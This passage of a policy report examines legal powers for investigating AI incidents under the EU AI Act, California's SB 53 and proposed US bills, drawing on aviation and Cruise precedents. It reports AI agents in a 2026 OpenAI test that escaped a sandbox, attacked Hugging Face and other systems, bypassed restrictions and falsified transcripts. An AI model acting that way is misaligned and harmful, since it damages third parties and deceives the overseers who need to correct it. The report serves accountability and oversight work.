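- Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
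- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It may do this when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

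The Commission's requests are binding because it can fine a developer for refusing one or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine itself, whereas the NTSB has to sue a company that ignores a subpoena. A company can challenge the Commission's fine in the EU's courts.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act could give investigators much of the access METR lacked at OpenAI. Experts appointed by the Commission could ask to run a model under changed conditions and test the developer's explanation of its behaviour. Investigating management would be harder, because neither Article 91 nor 92 lets officials enter offices or question staff under oath.

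The Commission also does not have to use these powers. As GovAI points out, the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation after an incident. The AI Office could accept a developer's report and take no further action.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but it is hard to show that the EU AI Act required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, sets out two doubts about whether it did.

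The first concerns the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage.

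The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Their examples include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment, possibly because the model has copied them out. LawAI argues from the word "self" that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is reasonable, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

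OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Under the code, developers should submit an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. If OpenAI first learned of the breach on 20 July, when it traced the stolen credentials, its initial report would have been due by 25 July.

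The second doubt is whether the Act covered the models. It applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI has said it never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act and that a useful report then had to cover the research model too.

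That argument may well be right, but it depends heavily on which models OpenAI was testing. Sol ran only a small share of the attacking agents. If OpenAI had used the research model alone, the legal case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, even though the attack would have looked nearly the same to Hugging Face.

Other incidents suggest that the EU is relying partly on developers' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

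### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. If software that ranks emergency patients gave a critically ill man a low priority and he died, the company that supplied it would have to report the incident within ten days of becoming aware of it. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

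The supplier must also investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is the Act's nearest equivalent to the rule against moving aircraft wreckage. It matters because even a well-meant repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets national authorities see a high-risk AI system's documentation and training data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. EU product-safety law also lets them carry out unannounced inspections and enter business premises.

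These rules have little effect yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements. Once those requirements apply, officials will have a clearer right to enter the offices of a company that sells recruitment software than those of a developer whose unreleased model has attacked another business. The Commission gets similar inspection powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, but these may not cover an in-house hacking test, which is hard to describe as a product.

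### State reporting laws

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

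Under SB 53, a developer's incident report only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. LawAI found nothing in the Act that lets Cal OES require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. If a developer wrote only that an agent had evaded its controls during testing, Cal OES could not use the Act to demand the test transcript.

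Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to the requirement quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. As LawAI points out, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

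New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, as LaRoche reports. All three states place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. An event that falls outside California's definition therefore falls outside New York's too, and New York's shorter reporting deadline does not apply to it.

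#### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. Only the Act's category for deceptive models could plausibly apply, since the others require actual harm.

Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July and found it uncertain whether each condition was met. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, so the test probably was not "designed to elicit" deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

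METR's discovery of falsified transcripts has since made the deception much easier to establish, but it has not settled whether the incident revealed a catastrophic risk. A developer may need weeks of investigation to decide that, and the law does not require it to investigate. As Arnold and Llerena argue, officials need incident reports to find out whether something dangerous has happened, so it makes little sense to require reports only once a developer knows that it has.

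SB 53's computing threshold is also a problem. LawAI notes that public information does not establish whether the research model exceeded it. More efficient training could let developers build equally capable models that stay below the threshold.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to leave out ordinary break-ins, such as one using a stolen employee password, but a much weaker reason to leave out attacks by the developer's own agents.

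### Investigations under general powers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to investigate OpenAI. His office announced an investigation in September (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and served the company with an investigative subpoena in October (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state sued on 16 November.

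The complaint suggests that official pressure led OpenAI to disclose information it had not volunteered. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit, but the state says the company told investigators of more than 80. The two figures may be based on different definitions.

But a count is much less useful than a description, and Bonta said OpenAI had failed to provide details of dozens of the incidents. The state also accused the company of stonewalling, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to. Now that the case is in court, Bonta can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and make staff answer questions under oath. A settlement could end that process before much of the evidence becomes public.

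The FTC and a Senate subcommittee also opened inquiries. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can cover documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of breaking the law. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

In cases like this, the FTC mainly enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can compare a developer's public statements about its safeguards with employees' messages to one another, which METR had not agreed to examine. But the FTC investigates largely in private, often settles cases, and has no duty to publish a full technical explanation. It could establish that a company misled its customers without finding out why an agent left its sandbox.

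Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses for inquiries related to possible legislation. A witness who defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt, but the full House or Senate normally has to vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. A letter from individual members is only a request. Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

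Committees are often most effective in public, because an executive who has to explain a missing record on television may produce it sooner, as Boeing did with its list of employees. But hearings are poorly suited to examining thousands of transcripts, and few committees employ people who could do it.

### GovAI's recommendations

The policy brief that GovAI published on 18 September makes seven recommendations:

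1. Require developers to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe-harbour arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
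7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third matters most, because reports and stored data achieve little unless someone independent examines them. It is also the hardest to write into law, because someone has to decide when an incident is serious enough, and a vague test could repeat the problem with SB 53.

LawAI's proposed amendments to the California law would improve on this by tying reporting to observable events. A developer would have to report if its model circumvented its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, without first judging what the event implied about catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by not looking.

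The Hugging Face case supports the recommendation on attribution. With a reliable way to identify the agents as OpenAI's, Hugging Face might have been able to ask the company to preserve its records as soon as it detected the intrusion.

### Federal proposals

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) notes that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents when they happen. Three bills in Congress deal with parts of this problem.

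The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. Unlike the state laws, the bill covers loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody is harmed, so an agent's escape from a sandbox would probably qualify. But the bill as introduced requires little detail in the report and gives the department no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents.

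The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials without investigative powers might struggle to gather the evidence for such a finding, especially if the developer disputed it.

Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a five-member board with subpoena power but no regulatory role, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would investigate major incidents and publish its findings and recommendations. It would also examine near misses and failures of government oversight, and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting close calls.

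This is the closest of the three bills to an NTSB for AI, but the proposed board would mainly investigate cybersecurity incidents. Its remit covers federal civilian systems and others, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. That could include the Hugging Face attack, but might exclude a case where a model helped someone make a biological weapon, which isn't necessarily a cybersecurity incident. Transocean's long dispute with the CSB is a good reason to settle the board's jurisdiction in the bill.

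Markey's board would also depend on hearing about incidents, but its own reporting system would be voluntary. FRONTIER's mandatory reports would help the board choose what to investigate, so the two bills would work better together.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would rely on voluntary reports of safety incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it defines these incidents broadly enough to include many near misses. But it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. This requirement would not have helped much with the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

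None of these bills has become law, and they will all lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Until then, sponsors can try to attach their proposals to larger bills that are likely to pass. A member of the new Congress can reintroduce the same text, but as a new bill it will have to start again in both chambers. House committ
ees' subpoenas also lapse when the Congress ends, though a new committee can reissue them. The Senate regards itself as a continuing body, so the change of Congress is less likely to disrupt the inquiry there.

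#### The White House reporting process

The White House has begun setting requirements without waiting for Congress. Hoefer reports that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in October, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

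No reporting statute backs the announcement, so compliance depends largely on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the government. Many have reason to, since the government buys AI and can cause problems for companies it dislikes. The process could therefore produce reports quickly. But a developer could stop cooperating, and a later administration could abandon the process as easily as this one abandoned the Cyber Safety Review Board.

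Having developers report to the Department of War creates another difficulty. According to LawAI, the department excluded Anthropic from part of its supply chain in March 2026 after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and the two have been in litigation since. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to send the department a candid account of its failures. An agency that neither buys developers' products nor litigates against them would be a better recipient.

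### California's next step

California has moved further towards rewriting its rules. In September the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations by 16 November, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. The resulting proposals would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

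The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes independent testing throughout training and release, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed evaluators would give the state unredacted findings, and that the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) would have to investigate after every shutdown order.

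Unredacted findings would be a big improvement on the terms METR had at OpenAI. Tying an investigation to a shutdown order is less helpful, because developers usually stop a failing model themselves. In July the attack had ended before state officials could have ordered anything. LawAI's proposal is stronger here because it would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings whether or not anyone had ordered a shutdown. It would also require developers to preserve evidence for five years.

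The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Members can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will be in office by the time any bill reaches the governor.

### Objections to stronger powers

Developers worry that investigators could expose trade secrets such as model weights, which can cost a great deal to produce but take only minutes to copy. But a government can give investigators access without letting them take copies away, and can punish officials who disclose what they see. The EU has a sensible compromise for high-risk systems, which lets officials demand source code only after trying less intrusive methods. A stricter rule would leave investigators unable to check the developer's account. Anthropic's decision to give METR researchers wide access to its internal systems weakens the claim that outsiders cannot work safely inside a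 developer.

Reports could also leak information that helps attackers. An agency that collected detailed accounts of every sandbox escape would have a collection of useful hacking methods to protect. It could reduce the danger by keeping only short notices in its own files and examining the technical evidence on the developer's premises. But too much secrecy could leave other developers unwarned. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let Cal OES share an incident report with other developers exposed to the same failure. A confidential warning could protect them without revealing to everyone else how to repeat the attack.

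The complaint that agencies duplicate each other's work is partly justified. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to deal with federal, state and European authorities, each with its own questions. Much of this repetition is avoidable. SB 53 already lets Cal OES recognise federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, as the text on Counsel Stack shows, so one report could satisfy both governments. For investigations, Congress could give one agency priority over the others, as the NTSB has, which would be better than overriding state laws and leaving nobody with the power to investigate.

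Expertise may be harder to find than legal authority. Arnold and Llerena warn that states often lack the staff and knowledge to handle serious AI risks, and they expect governments to rely partly on outside evaluators. The best-known evaluators already work with the companies they would investigate. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reported. The California panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which would remove some of that pressure. But the state would still have few evaluators to choose from unless it also trained and paid its own investigators.

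Authorities have less power over models and staff in other countries. The Commission cannot easily search an office in San Francisco, but it can restrict a model's sale in the EU and base a fine on the developer's worldwide turnover. Developers based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there who can supply documents. An American state has much less influence over a Chinese developer with no office or customers in the state.

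Open models make it harder to get evidence from developers, because anyone can download one and run it without the developer's knowledge. The developer may have no transcript of the failure, and the person who ran the model may be impossible to find. However, an investigator can download the same model and replay the incident without the developer's permission, if someone has kept a record of the agent's instructions.

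## Testimony, confidentiality and protection from blame

Investigators can rarely learn from documents and logs why an engineer ignored an alarm or a manager approved a test with fewer safeguards. They have to ask the people involved, who answer more freely if nobody can use their words against them. But the people harmed may need the same answers to win compensation, and a court may need them to decide whether someone committed a crime. The usual compromise is to protect certain records or witnesses and leave the underlying facts open to everyone.

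### What accident investigators keep confidential

Annex 13 protects records including witness statements to investigators, cockpit voice recordings and their transcripts, medical information and drafts of the final report. A state may release these for purposes other than the investigation only if an authority it has designated decides that the reasons for release outweigh the likely harm to current and future investigations. The final report may include protected material only where it matters to the analysis. An investigator cannot promise a witness complete secrecy, because the authority may later decide that a criminal court should have the statement.

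American practice is more open in one respect, since the NTSB publishes transcripts of many witness interviews, although federal law forbids it to release cockpit audio. It relies more on limiting how people can use its conclusions. Section 1154 of Title 49 bars the use of any part of a Board report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The NTSB's regulations define "report" narrowly, so claimants can still use much of the other material from an investigation.

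| Material | Can a claimant use it in a damages suit? |
|---|---|
| The Board's report, including the probable cause | No |
| Investigators' factual reports | Yes |
| An investigator's testimony | Yes, but only about facts, and normally in a deposition and not at trial |
| Unpublished cockpit recordings and transcripts | Only if a judge reviews them privately and decides that a fair trial requires it |
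| The company's own maintenance records, emails and designs | Yes, through the ordinary process for obtaining evidence |

If the NTSB's finding of probable cause could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the companies' engineers would probably be as guarded in its working groups as they would be in front of a jury. Because the finding can't be used in such lawsuits, injured passengers have to pay their own experts to prove something the Board has already concluded. That seems tolerable as long as they can get the facts. The ban covers only civil suits for damages, so it gives no protection against prosecutors.

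Reports on AI failures have no comparable protection. A claimant suing OpenAI could offer the company's own technical report as evidence against it. METR's report would be harder to use, since a court might well treat it as hearsay (a statement made outside court and offered as proof), but the claimant's lawyers could learn from it which transcripts to demand. A developer therefore has a reason to restrict outside investigators even if it doesn't want to hide anything from the public.

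### The right to stay silent

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to answer a question if the truthful answer could help convict them. The right applies in an accident inquiry as well as in a criminal trial. Companies do not have this right, so an AI company could not use it to withhold transcripts, but an employee who approved a dangerous test could use it to refuse to answer questions about the test.

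Robert Kaluza, one of BP's two senior supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon, used his right to remain silent when federal investigators called him to testify in 2010. Prosecutors charged him two years later, and in 2016 a jury acquitted him of the only charge that remained. Staying silent was sensible for him, but it deprived investigators of an important witness.

A government can overcome such a refusal to testify by granting immunity. The usual form in the United States is use immunity, which stops prosecutors from using the testimony or anything they learn from it. They can still bring a case on independent evidence, but proving that the evidence is independent can be very hard. Congress gave Oliver North use immunity in 1987 so that he would testify on television about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him of three offences in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside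 because his testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses.

British inquiries use a narrower promise. In early 2020, witnesses from companies that had worked on Grenfell Tower, where a fire had killed 72 people, indicated they might refuse to answer questions. The Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use a witness's oral evidence against that witness. The promise did not cover documents, so the police could still build cases from emails and contracts. Lawyers for the bereaved objected, but the promise was given and the witnesses testified.

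In the Post Office inquiry, by contrast, Sir Wyn Williams refused to seek such an undertaking for Gareth Jenkins, the former Fujitsu engineer, who gave evidence anyway. An inquiry is therefore wise to check whether a witness will actually refuse to give evidence before it offers any protection.

### Fear of retaliation

Legal protection does little for someone who mainly fears their own manager. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The FAA ran air traffic control there, so its staff were important witnesses.

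Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told senators in 2026 that many witnesses had been afraid to talk. Some did not want formal interviews and others would not give their names, according to AVweb's *NTSB Chair Slams FAA Safety Culture in Senate Hearing*. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* quotes her as saying that she had made everyone commit at the Board's own hearing not to retaliate, but that retaliation happened anyway. She also complained that the FAA had denied the Board access to some reports.

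Neither article describes a particular act of retaliation, and the FAA did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Still, Homendy was describing her own investigation, and her account is believable because a manager can easily punish someone for an interview without mentioning it, by moving them to worse shifts or passing them over for promotion.

The Board had 50 to 60 people on the case and gathered 19,000 pages of evidence, so it could often use other sources to confirm what a nervous witness said. An AI investigation may have fewer other sources. Only a handful of engineers may have worked on a particular training run, and their employer could probably guess which of them had talked. This is a strong argument for METR's proposal that developers let outside investigators interview staff privately, although a company that arranged the interviews would still know who took part.

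### Cruise and the incomplete account

Companies can also appear to cooperate without being fully candid. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Because its software misclassified the collision, the taxi then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

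Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong with Cruise's disclosures to officials. The firm interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and published its report in January 2024. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known before the meetings with officials that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in the meetings, and the company's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also omitted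 it.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead anyone.

The penalties came later:

| Date | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
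| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

In the last of these, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more forgiving conclusion, although the firm assessed the whole response while prosecutors concentrated on one filing. The difference is a good reason not to treat a company's own lawyers as the final judges of its honesty.

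The penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. An AI developer might likewise care more about permission to release a model than about a fine for a misleading report.

### Lawyers and internal reports

Quinn Emanuel's findings are available because Cruise chose to publish them, but a company can often keep such work confidential. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a developer cannot make a server log privileged by emailing it to a lawyer, though it may be able to withhold an analysis of that log.

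The limits became clearer after a hacker stole data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019. The bank already had a contract for Mandiant, a security company, to respond to such incidents. After the breach, Capital One's outside lawyers signed an agreement for Mandiant to do the same kind of work on the same terms, but report to the lawyers. They passed Mandiant's report on the technical causes of the breach to the bank, which shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

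Customers suing Capital One demanded the report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The bank expected litigation, but it had not shown that the report would have been different otherwise. The existing contract, the unchanged scope of work and the wide distribution suggested that the bank needed the report for ordinary business reasons.

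The retailer Target had done better by running two investigations. One team investigated for business purposes, while another helped the lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015 a court let Target withhold most of the second team's work.

An AI developer has to find out why its agents attacked another company before it can safely run them again, so most of its root-cause analysis is ordinary business under the Capital One reasoning. The federal practices of October 2026 strengthen that argument because they call for an after-action report whether or not anyone sues. A developer could still give its lawyers a separate team, as Target did.

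This may be good legal advice, but it can make the technical work worse. If engineers expect claimants to read the business report, they may leave out their most candid conclusions or share them only in conversation, and the next team then has to rediscover the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance.

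Privilege can also keep findings from outsiders the company has invited. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes legally privileged information, so METR might see every log of a failure but not the best explanation of it. Sharing the explanation is risky for the developer, because most American courts hold that voluntarily disclosing privileged material to a regulator waives the privilege against everyone else. The agreement could reduce the problem by requiring a full technical account outside the lawyers' file.

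### Whistleblowers at AI developers

Employees who disagree with the official account need a lawful way to say so. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. It also may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

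These protections are useful but narrow. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who looked after OpenAI's package store, where the agents put their message board, might not qualify. The employee also has to report to someone the Act lists, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The list does not include journalists or outside investigators such as METR. Because the Act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, someone who reported an incident like the Hugging Face attack might also have trouble showing that the Act protected them. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law.

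Confidentiality agreements discourage people from coming forward before any of these rules applies. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after public criticism, and Altman apologised. Such an agreement cannot stop someone from answering a subpoena, but it can keep them from volunteering information that investigators may need in order to know whom to subpoena.

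### OpenAI's evidence in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified before the Australian Parliament's joint select committee on AI.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that he began with an apology. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and now accepted that it should have given partial information sooner. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not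 good enough’* reported that when the committee asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI had since alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

Almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, released on 23 November at a senator's request, provide a partial check. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Twenty-nine days later, on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency did not notice the message until the next day, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

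The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified. It disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, so it was not a cover-up. But a busy official could easily have mistaken it for a helpful report from a researcher. OpenAI may have needed time to check whether the model had reached patients' records, but that did not justify withholding a first warning for a month.

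Kwon said OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. The company was using about 7,000 processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, costing more than $500,000 a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The committee could not repeat either search, and neither company, as reported, said what share of known incidents its search could find.

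Kwon took little legal risk in Australia by apologising. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 stops Australian courts from using what a witness tells a parliamentary committee as proof of wrongdoing. The Act also makes it an offence to punish someone for giving such evidence. But it does not bind courts in California, where the state sued OpenAI the following month.

Australian committees can also hear evidence in private, but the press accounts mention only public testimony from Kwon. Private sessions can be justified for details that would help someone repeat an attack, but the US Senate's experience is a reason not to use them more widely. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the Senate for holding nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in 2023 and releasing no comprehensive public record of them. Nobody outside could assess what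 the technology executives had claimed. A committee that must hear evidence in private can at least keep a transcript and publish a summary.

Altman had declined to appear, and Australia could do little to compel an executive living in California. Stan (2026) had reported in September that Altman and Amodei would also miss a Senate inquiry, although Anthropic had asked for another date. In the United States, OpenAI answered questions from House Democrats about its monitoring but did not send the logs, The Next Web (2026) reported.

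### The argument over safe harbours

GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours that would spare companies some of the legal consequences of an incident if they reported it early and candidly. Kwon's admission that Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own is a strong argument for them.

Aviation has the most experience with confidential reporting and protection from blame. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a private pilot describes entering restricted airspace by mistake because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction. The pilot reported it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the sender and passes on only the rest. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

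EU Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain events. It also requires identifying details to be removed and generally protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that this shows a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment, and suggests a similar approach to serious incidents under the AI Act.

This approach is called "just culture", a term the safety researcher Sidney Dekker made popular. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to organisations that build AI. In Dekker's view, people should feel safe reporting problems to those who can fix them, and organisations should spend money on improvements rather than legal defence. According to the paper, however, aviation's good reputation did not stop Boeing from developing a culture that led to unsafe designs.

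But these schemes mainly protect individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. A pilot usually gains nothing from a mistake and loses their livelihood if they lose their licence. A developer may have saved money or released a model sooner by taking the risk that caused the incident. If reporting the incident early excused the developer from paying for the damage, it could keep what it gained while the victim went uncompensated.

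Anonymity would also work badly. Thousands of pilots might have strayed into the same airspace, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts only about five leading AI developers in the United States, so any useful description of a sandbox escape might identify the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing narrative with categories broad enough to contain many reports. Investigators could use such reports to find trends but would learn almost nothing about a particular failure.

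The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop to their other obligations. Cruise's conduct supports this. Its staff already had a legal duty to report fully, and the law firm attributed their failure to bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, which immunity would not obviously have addressed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise suggests that clearer liability would give companies a reason to investigate properly, and proposes combining it with an easy, anonymous way to report.

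A scheme can reward candour without forgiving the harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes liability safe harbours but also a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The bond is attractive because the victim gives up nothing, although someone would still have to judge good faith.

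A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers another model. It stops claimants from using a company's mandatory incident report in court, or any drafts written solely to prepare it. Claimants can still sue over the attack and obtain the logs and messages that the company had anyway. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have sent the government a frank first account of the Hugging Face case on 20 July without giving plaintiffs a new document to use in court. Hugging Face could still have used the agents' transcripts to claim for the damage. The protection should not apply if the report is knowingly false, as Cruise's was.

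## How findings are challenged

A company, a bereaved family or a foreign government can object to almost anything in an investigation's conclusions. It helps to identify the exact objection, because evidence that answers one may be irrelevant to another.

| What the critic attacks | Typical complaint | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | An event did not happen, or happened differently | Another record of the same event |
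| The causal inference | The events happened, but they do not explain the failure | A test that separates the competing explanations |
| The investigator's independence | The investigator had a reason to prefer this answer | Someone else repeating the work |
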